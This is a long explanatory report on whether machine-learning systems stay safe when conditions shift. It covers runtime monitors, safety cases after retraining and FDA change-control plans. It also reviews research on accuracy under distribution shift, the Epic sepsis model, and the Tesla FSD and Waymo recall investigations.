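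The flag goes into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities for events that affect one another. Other inputs describe the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. The network outputs a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the critical failure state, the vehicle should switch to a simpler form of cruise control. For a vehicle at 40 km/h, below the speed limit it had read, the flag raised the probability of critical failure from 4% to 54%, although the vehicle's speed and distance gave no cause for concern.

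This is more informative than a bare alarm because the response can depend on the rest of the situation, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers took the sign images from one public collection and chose mostly signs that the network had misread, so the experiment didn't test a real change of conditions. The network had read the sign correctly in one of the flagged cases at 40 km/h, and SafeML also missed some errors. The probability of critical failure was 54.08% in all six flagged cases at that speed, so the degree of unfamiliarity made no difference. For this to count as continuing assurance, someone would need to check the 54% against how often the network is wrong when SafeML raises a flag.

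### Keeping the safety case valid after retraining

Once the company has confirmed a harmful shift, it will probably want to retrain the model. The safety case describes the old model, and even a small change in training data can affect a model in ways engineers cannot predict. Current practice would therefore be to repeat the whole assurance process. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at York, 2023) proposes repeating only the parts that the change affects.

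The process has three stages. In the first, the team uses AMLAS to build the model and its safety case, then looks through the case for assumptions that could become false and bases a monitor on each one. For instance, the team might accept 87% accuracy on some object because the vehicle meets it only once every 10 hours, which means one error about every 77 hours. If the vehicle starts to meet the object every 2 hours, it will make an error about every 15 hours even if its accuracy stays the same, so the monitor counts encounters.

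Picardi and colleagues also suggest ways to find errors without labelled data. If a car reads a 30 mph sign while its satellite receiver places it on a British motorway, it has probably misread the sign. Frequent emergency stops can be a sign that something is wrong before anyone is hurt.

In the second stage, people examine each alarm and decide what it means for the safety case. They may restrict where the system operates instead of changing the model. For example, the airline could stop using the runway finder at one airport the same day.

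The third stage is retraining. In transfer learning, engineers keep most of a neural network's layers fixed and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues hope engineers could also keep the matching parts of the safety case, and collect new evidence only for the new data and the retrained layers.

This would save a great deal of work, but retraining the other layers can still change the model's behaviour. Suppose the fixed layers reduce an image to two features, with values of 3 and 1, and the last layer subtracts twice the second from the first. The result is 1, and the model detects a runway. If retraining changes the multiplier from 2 to 4, the result is −1 and the model no longer detects the runway, although the fixed layers have not changed. Developers would therefore have to repeat tests of the whole model in clear air, even if they retrained it only to improve performance in fog. Picardi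 and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for assuring part of a retrained model, or guidance on when to retrain and when to restrict use.

### Medical devices

Medicine has the most developed regulation of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before sale, and a significant change normally requires a new application. For many devices, as Dong and colleagues explain, the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

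Since December 2022, American law has let medical device manufacturers get certain future changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, a plan for AI software has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make any change that follows it without submitting a new application.

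For example, the maker of software that looks for tumours on lung scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of tumours in 500 fresh scans, with no loss of accuracy on the old scanners.

A plan has to control how often the manufacturer may repeat a test and whether it may reuse the scans, because repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer tries 20 that pass or fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

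These plans fit the view well in one respect, because the regulator approves a way of changing the product as well as the product itself. They still require foresight, since a manufacturer can get advance approval only for changes it has thought of. They also mainly govern changes to the software, so someone still has to notice when a hospital's patients or scanners change.

In September 2025, the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. It asked which measures and data sources people were using, what should trigger a closer look, and how to respond when performance declines. The request set no new requirements, and the comment period closed in December.

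The FDA's revised quality rules for device makers took effect in February 2026. They incorporate the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to gather feedback on products after production. The rules apply to all medical devices and don't specify how much accuracy an AI model may lose or how quickly its maker must detect the loss.

### The people who meet the shift first

When a shift is harmful, part of the evidence gathered in service is the harm it causes. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would kill three people on average over Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Kalra told Congress that learning on the road puts early adopters and other road users at risk. Pedestrians have not agreed to that risk, though early adopters may have.

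The usual reply is staged release, in which a company starts small and expands after each successful stage. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports an argument by Bishop and colleagues that this practice, which they call "confidence bootstrapping", is inevitable. Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk during the expansion. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the method calculates a minimum probability that the system will run without failure for a limited future period, and ties each expansion to that figure.

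Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company that has t₀ failure-free approaches and no other evidence, and wants a 99% chance of completing the next stage without a failure, can include only t₀/99 approaches in that stage. This increases the company's total experience by about 1%. Increasing it tenfold takes 229 such stages, and the chance of completing them all without a failure is 0.99^229, or 10%. The chance is the same for one large step, t₀/(10t₀). Small stages therefore don't make a first failure less likely unless the company learns enough between them to improve the system, but they do let it stop sooner after a failure.

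Limiting the number of flights also reduces the harm done before an alarm. Suppose the runway finder's miss rate jumps to 5%, the test needs 200 labelled approaches to detect the change, and labels take a week to arrive. Fewer flights during that week would mean fewer missed runways before the alarm.

| Approaches per day | Approaches before the alarm | Misses before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 | 14 |
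| 100 | 900 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 7,200 | 360 |

Most of the misses in the largest fleet occur while the company waits for labels. The company could prevent many of them by processing records within a day. A miss does not necessarily endanger an aircraft, because the crew may see the runway or have another landing aid, but a driverless car has no crew to help.

One drawback of a small fleet is that it meets rare conditions less often. A year of flawless landings at one desert airport would provide no evidence about landing in snow. The company would do better to add one condition at a time, for example by allowing denser fog only after enough successful approaches in lighter fog. Even then, the first approach in volcanic ash would come without warning, and an ash cloud could affect every aircraft in the region on the same day. Because the aircraft run identical software, they would probably make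 similar mistakes.

Aircraft can collect evidence about the runway finder more safely by recording its boxes while the crew lands by other means, so that a miss harms nobody. The camera captures much the same view whether or not anyone uses the boxes. This weakens the claim that only deployment can resolve the uncertainty, at least for a system that observes and doesn't steer. A self-driving car is harder to test this way because its movements affect what other drivers do next. In both cases, recording is safe only while the older method remains available.

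In her proposals to Congress, Kalra recommended low-risk pilot projects in restricted areas, with stricter safety thresholds for wider use. At the time, an American manufacturer could sell at most 2,500 vehicles a year under each safety-based exemption from the federal vehicle standards, and legislators were considering raising the limit to 100,000. She suggested starting with a smaller number and raising it only after the vehicles had proved safe in use. She also wanted companies to share data on miles driven, crashes and other failures.

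Reporting duties would let one operator's discovery of a shift help protect another operator's customers. In the United States, medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and companies that run automated cars must report certain crashes. These duties work only if someone connects the harm with the product. A crash is obvious, but if a scanner change makes software miss one more tumour in a hundred, no single patient's case would reveal the decline.

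Crash reports are also hard to interpret without the distance driven. IIHS notes that the United States has no national requirement to report it, and that most companies with highly automated vehicles release few figures or none. If a company's reported crashes doubled in a year, a regulator without those figures could not tell whether the company's cars had become more dangerous or had driven twice as far.

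## Does accuracy in testing predict accuracy after a shift?

Collecting evidence in service is slow, and people may be hurt in the meantime. The company could avoid much of this delay and risk if a good score in testing reliably meant a good score after conditions change. Its 99% would then count as evidence about fog, new airports and new cameras, and raising it would strengthen the whole safety case. If accuracy after a shift doesn't follow accuracy in testing, the company needs separate evidence of accuracy after a shift.

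Detectors A and B swapped ranks when fog became more common, but their figures were fictional. The example of the unrepainted taxiway showed that no method can predict the new accuracy for every possible shift, but accuracy may be easier to predict under the shifts that occur in practice. Researchers have trained thousands of models to test this.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for it by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. They then ran at least 65 existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

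Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the models finished in almost the same order as before, and a simple formula described the change:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

For a model that scored 78.3% on the old images, the formula gives 66.7% on the new ones, and the measured figure was 67.0%.

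Sampling error could explain a difference of about one point at most. The newest models tended to lose slightly less accuracy than older ones, which is evidence against the idea that the drop came from years of tuning models to the old test images. Such tuning should have made the newest models lose the most, since they had the most of it behind them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models nearly recovered their original scores.

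The result is useful for choosing between models but troubling for anyone who has to state a level of performance. Even though the shift was about as mild as anyone could arrange, a claim of 83% accuracy in a safety case would have been wrong by 11 points.

### A straight line through thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. Both axes used the probit scale, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% covers about eleven times the distance of a step from 50% to 51%.

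On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Change of conditions | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Artificial fog on small photographs | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
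| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |
| Random pixel noise on small photographs | Not given | 0.44 |

The fog result looks especially encouraging for the runway finder. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating accuracy in testing to accuracy after a shift, but not away from that line.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why this happens. Suppose the images of two classes scatter around two centres. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the scatter by γ, and also moves the centres in some random direction. For a model that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

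probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a model that scored 95% falls to 87.5%, and one that scored 99% falls to 94.8%. All the models lose accuracy according to the same rule because the random movement barely affects them. Images have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any given model relies on.

The linear relationship between accuracy in testing and accuracy after a shift breaks down when the shift is not random in relation to the models. An opponent who knew the models could choose a shift that hurt some of them far more than others. Pixel noise can also disrupt the relationship, because it changes images in ways that real photographs hardly vary, and models differ in how strongly they react to those changes. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as real images, the R²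 of the linear fit rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The linear relationship between accuracy in testing and accuracy after a shift has held up better as a description of particular benchmarks than as a general rule. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites a later large study by Wenzel and colleagues that found the relationship on only some datasets. It also cites a suggestion that the relationship is common because many benchmarks contain only mild shifts. NICO++, a later benchmark, supports this suggestion. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), it showed that earlier datasets had covered a narrow range of shifts.

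Pretrained models, which learn from a large general collection of data before engineers adapt them to a task, do not always follow the usual line relating accuracy in testing to accuracy after a shift. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on that line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife images. Two versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, scored slightly above the line on small photographs without any training for that task. It is harder to tell which conditions are new to a model when its earlier training was more varied.

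### Equal in testing, far apart afterwards

The satellite and wildlife images come from *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020). It collects shifts that occur in real use instead of adding artificial damage to pictures. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* notes that even methods that excel on artificial tasks still lose a lot of accuracy on these datasets.

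Miller and colleagues' clearest counterexample also comes from WILDS. Its Camelyon17 dataset contains images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently, and the model has to decide whether each image includes any tumour. Among models that scored 95% on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The differences remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

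D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training task is underspecified when it leaves open which of many equally accurate models the algorithm will produce. For example, one runway detector might learn to rely on the white stripes, and another on the contrast between dark tarmac and green grass. Both might find 99% of the runways in the test. If a dry summer then bleaches the grass, only the detector that relies on stripes will still work, but their identical test scores could not have shown which one to choose. Teney and colleagues note that on Camelyon17, changing only the random numbers used in training is enough to produce models whose performance varies widely at the new hospital.

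The company could try to choose between such models with a tougher test that scores images with and without the green grass separately. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports mixed results from this approach on a dataset called Follicles. When the misleading feature was labelled correctly, the top-scoring model generalised best, but models with similar scores still differed noticeably after the shift. When an automated method supplied the labels, choosing by score was about as good as choosing at random, possibly because the method had found a different misleading feature. A company that does not know which shortcut its model has taken therefore can't rely on this test.

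### When higher test scores go with lower accuracy later

Underspecification makes the test score uninformative. A higher test score can also be a bad sign when a model has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps in the test data but misleads elsewhere. If most runways in the company's images lie beside a coast, a detector can gain a little accuracy by looking for the sea. Relying more on the sea then raises its test score but lowers its accuracy at inland airports.

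Teney and colleagues trained 1,000 models on Camelyon17 by retraining only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, with ten random starts for each and up to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on a new one. The differences in test accuracy were small, so the team also used a method that forces models to rely on different features. This produced a wider range of models and a much clearer reversal. The team also found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

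They also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. When they plotted only the models with ten passes and put all ten networks on one chart, the downward slopes disappeared. The models formed a vertical band, with similar test scores but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. Developers usually keep the version with the best test score, so where the reversal holds, they discard the versions that would do best after the shift.

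Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, investigated what can make accuracy after a shift fall as accuracy before it rises. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images, after arranging the data so that the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the right answer. With correct labels, accuracy before and after the shift still rose together. The relationship reversed when they also corrupted labels with a probability of one half and trained the models until they had memorised every label. When they stopped training earlier, the relationship was positive again, but weaker. The misleading clue alone was therefore not enough to cause the reversal, at least on these data.

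A small calculation illustrates their theory. A model that memorises wrong labels gives a little weight to many irrelevant features. Suppose its score for a runway image is 2 from the useful features, plus 0.05 times each of 100 irrelevant ones, and that a score below zero is an error. If the irrelevant features vary independently around zero with a spread of 1, their effects mostly cancel, adding a spread of only 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 to the score. The model then makes an error on about 3 images in 100,000. Now suppose the shift moves every irrelevant feature by half a unit in the harmful direction. These effects add up instead of cancelling, so the average score falls by 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 and the model gets 84% of the images wrong. An ordinary test could hardly distinguish this model from one with 20 irrelevant features, but the same shift would lower the second model's average score by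 only 0.5, and it would still make almost no errors.

In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, where half the labels were wrong, larger training sets raised accuracy in testing but lowered it after the shift. A careful company would accept far fewer wrong labels, so the experiment shows that they can cause this pattern but not how often they do in practice.

### Patients hidden in an average

Even where the line appears, it may hold only on average. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows an abnormality. The training images came from four collections, and the shifted test used 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect rising line and −1 a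 perfect falling one. The researchers then searched for images on which the relationship reversed and found 55,000, or 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

Higher accuracy in testing can go with higher overall accuracy after a shift but lower accuracy for most patients. Suppose model P scores 90% in testing and model Q scores 85%. At a new hospital, P is right for 80% of patients in a group that makes up 77% of the total, and Q is right for 82%. Among the remaining 23% of patients, P is right 90% of the time and Q 70%. Overall, P scores 82.3% at the new hospital and Q scores 79.2%, so P has the higher score both in testing and after the shift, although it is less accurate for the larger group.

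A search for images that reverse the correlation will usually find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the selected images on models not used in the search. They also showed that the positive correlation held in random selections of images but was weak in the images most models got wrong. The size of the reversed group varied widely between tasks. In a test on sketches of everyday objects, the search found a clear reversal in only about 6% of images.

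These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they used new models on the same images. A hospital would need to identify patients in the reversed group in advance, which is much harder. The researchers found that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But one pleural label applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, so it does not separate the groups well.

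The claims about this work vary in strength. The preprint's abstract calls the rising line "often" an artifact of pooling, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues' published abstract uses "can be". In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim, that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.60 across 1,800 models shows a tendency, but doesn't by itself show that the top model came last.

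The newest designs among these models were vision transformers and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The results therefore don't show how much pooling hides reversals in today's much larger models.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Hospitals have faced this question with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Hospitals commonly introduce such tools without first checking them on their own patients.

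Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of the model in 2021, and other teams followed. Several of these studies found that the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external test results from 0.47 to 0.83.

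*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests reasons for the gap between Epic's results and those of outsiders. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so this predictor can raise the model's score in testing without giving the doctor new information. Another is that Epic tested the model against labels that were not based on clinical criteria.

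Epic released a second version in November 2022, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports. It uses a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, of which 7,401 involved sepsis.

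| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic's own figures for the new version, from three sites, ranged from 0.83 to 0.86, so they were a fair guide to what outsiders found. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version scored higher than the old one at every site, so the ranking held in new places, as it did with ImageNet.

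But to use a ranking for an alarm, a hospital has to choose the score that triggers it, and the score that caught 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught a smaller share of its cases, and it could not have predicted this from the developer's range of 0.83 to 0.86.

The 60% also leaves out some missed cases. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Of every 100 cases there, about 70 remained, and the alarm caught 60% of those, or about 42.

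Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours leaves fewer alerts, but most are still false.

All four health systems had tuned the new version on their own patients, so the study does not cleanly test whether accuracy survives a shift or show how the untuned version would have performed. Alarms may also prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital check performance locally. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

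### From many models to one detector

Suppose someone has tested hundreds of detectors in a certain kind of fog and drawn the line, and it predicts an accuracy of 90% for the company's detector. How far out could that be? Assume that the detectors' accuracies in this fog have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. Their typical distance from the line is then

0.5 × √(1 − R²)

With an R² of 0.99, this is 0.05, and the company can expect an accuracy between about 88% and 92%. With the R² of 0.44 that Miller and colleagues found for pixel noise, it is 0.37, which widens the range to about 70% to 98%. Both ranges also assume that the company's detector resembles those used to fit the line, and the wildlife results show that a model with a different training history can fall on a different line.

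When two detectors have similar accuracies, it is harder to predict which will do better after a shift. Detectors A and B have average accuracies of 99.03% and 98.75%. If the line has a slope of 1 on the probit scale and each detector deviates from it independently, the chance that A does worse than B in the new fog is about 9% with an R² of 0.99 and 43% with an R² of 0.44. A high correlation among models whose test scores run from 21% to 83%, like those that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNet, mostly reflects the large differences between them, so it is much less useful to a company choosing between two good detectors.

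A more basic difficulty is that drawing the line takes labelled images from the new condition. If the company has labelled images of the fog, it can run its own detector on them instead. Without them, it can't draw the line, and it can't confidently use one from another dataset, because the slope varies. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in much the same way, each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.69 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

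Without other evidence, test accuracy is still a sensible way to choose between candidates that differ widely. A record of similar detectors staying close to the line in similar fogs could also justify some confidence before testing starts, like the 80% belief in the conservative Bayesian calculation. The company still needs labelled approaches in the thickest fog to support the claim that this detector misses at most 15% of runways there.

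## Do monitors and fallbacks work when conditions change?

Until the company has those approaches, it could avoid using the runway finder in the thickest fog and rely on a monitor and a fallback if an aircraft flies into such fog anyway. The aircraft would have to notice the fog in time and respond strongly enough, and the response would have to stay safe even if thirty aircraft needed it in the same hour. There is evidence on all of this from American roads, where many cars already drive with learned software and regulators publish much of what goes wrong.

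### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to see the road. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. It then introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began investigating this monitor in October 2024 after four reported crashes. It closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then, the number of crashes had risen to nine, with one person killed and another injured.

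The monitor allegedly fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately, but NHTSA has not concluded that this defect exists. Its investigators reported that, in the crashes they reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. They found further crashes in Tesla's responses where the monitor detected no problem or warned too late. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

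NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, this is often the last step before a recall. Jalopnik, citing the news site Electrek, puts the number of vehicles involved at 3,203,754.

Tesla told NHTSA that an updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It started work on that update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla has also said publicly that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminates degradation from glare. Its website states in small print that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that the car is not autonomous. On this account, the driver is the fallback and should have been watching throughout. NHTSA is concerned that drivers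 may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Even by Tesla's estimate, the update would have made no difference to six of the nine crashes. But nobody can calculate a detection rate from these crashes, because the list leaves out foggy drives on which the monitor gave good warnings and no crash followed. Some crashes may also be missing. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

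The agency asked for much of the missing information on 2 July 2026, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It wants counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor, the number of test examples with fog, glare or dust, and the miles that customers drive with FSD each month. It also wants four time intervals for each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver:

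1. from the condition coming into view to the system recognising it
2. from recognition to the decision to carry on or disengage
3. from first detection to the alert
4. from the alert to disengagement

Suppose a fog bank comes into view 200 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 metres per second. The car will reach it in eight seconds. If the monitor takes three seconds to detect the fog and one more to sound an alert, the driver has four seconds left. If detection takes seven seconds, the alert sounds as the car enters the fog. Glare can be worse, since a car that rounds a bend into low sun gets no advance view of it.

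NHTSA also asked how far away the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These distances determine how fast the car can safely go. With a speed of v, a reaction time of t and braking at a rate of a,

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) needs 120 metres to stop, covering 45 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and 75 metres while braking at 6 metres per second per second. If fog cuts the detection distance to 80 metres, the car would hit a stationary lorry at about 22 metres per second. It could stop in time if it had already slowed to 23 metres per second when it detected the lorry. A system that estimated its own detection distance could therefore reduce speed as visibility fell, and would depend less on a driver reacting to a sudden alarm.

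NHTSA's request for a list of reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise is harder to answer, because Tesla can list only those it has discovered. The agency also quotes Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a company post saying that it can drive in a whiteout. It asked Tesla whether such statements match what the system can do by design and in testing. If FSD could operate in all conditions, its monitor would have no operating limits to check.

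The request also covers the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested details of any changes meant to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause. A manufacturer has an understandable motive for quieter alarms, because most alarms are false when departures are rare, and drivers dislike them. It is not publicly known whether that was Tesla's motive.

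One of the papers Tesla gave investigators was titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA has asked for everything connected with it. Jalopnik argues that fog and glare have little effect on radar, so it might have detected obstacles that the cameras missed. Musk argued for removing radar because vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He has a point about driving, since software must decide which sensor to use when two conflict. But the conflict is useful to a monitor. If radar shows an object 80 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the system has a reason to slow down that it could not get from the cameras alone. Using radar this way also causes more false alarms, because radar is sometimes wrong too.

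NHTSA had asked Tesla, for each relevant software change, whether it intended to file a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, so in July that question was still open.

### Floodwater on a 40 mph road

A Waymo robotaxi detected a dangerous change but responded too weakly. On 20 April 2026, the empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The incident followed severe weather in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

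Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company said that a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects water on a faster road, but it left the field for the cause of the defect blank.

The car probably had the braking power to stop. From 40 mph, gentle braking at 3 metres per second per second takes about 53 metres. The harder part is deciding when to stop, because most water on a road is shallow and a car that halts on a fast road may get hit from behind. Suppose driving into a real flood does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop. If p is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping is better when

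p × 20 > (1 − p) × 1

which means whenever p exceeds about 5%. A car that merely slows has chosen a middle course, and it is a good one if the extra seconds let the car find out how deep the water is. If the car still doesn't know when it reaches the edge, it has to stop. Slowing down is a fallback only if it ends in something safe.

Waymo's interim remedy did not change that decision. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. Restricting the ODD this way protected the whole fleet within a day, but it relies on forecasts rather than on the cars' ability to detect floods. If forecasts kept cars away from 80% of floods, cars that met the other 20% would still have the old software. The final remedy was "currently under development" on 11 May,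 when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy.

The forecast failed within weeks, when several Waymo cars got stuck in water during a May storm in Atlanta and one needed recovery. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the recall's restrictions were in place but the streets flooded before the National Weather Service sent a flash-flood advisory. Waymo added that such alerts are only one of its inputs.

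A journalist from the newspaper was riding in one of the cars and reported that it got stuck three times. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded car park, where a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, which had more water, while traffic in the left lane was getting through more easily. One passenger's experience can't give a failure rate, but the car park incident shows how a fallback can fail. Pulling over was sensible, but the car did it in a place that the same flood had made unsafe.

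AJC also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer. Weather restrictions could not help in that case, so safety would depend entirely on the car.

Waymo suspended service in six American cities after that week's storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Before a storm reached San Francisco in November, the company this time followed the forecast and cut its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere before Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. Several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis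 get stuck* (2026).

Reducing the fleet limited the number of cars at risk, which was an improvement on Atlanta. Whatever Waymo had changed in the software by then, it still relied on taking cars off the road. A taxi company can do that because passengers have other ways to travel. An airline could also switch off the runway finder for a day if the airport had another landing aid.

### Construction zones and school buses

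Waymo's other recalls show how hard it is to tell whether a fix to a car's response is good enough. In six incidents in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

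In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible reasons. The software might have failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, the car would have entered the roadworks while responding to another danger. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and released an update that made the cars better at recognising roadworks, gave roadworks higher priority and reduced speed when a car might be in them. All 3,871 vehicles in the recall had the update by 29 June.

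In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after further construction-zone incidents, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It then filed another recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo attributes the new incidents to unusual circumstances and says that nobody reported a collision or an injury (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). It was still working on a remedy. The June update may well have fixed the faults it targeted, but engineers can repair a response only for circumstances they have identified, and lanes can be closed in many ways.

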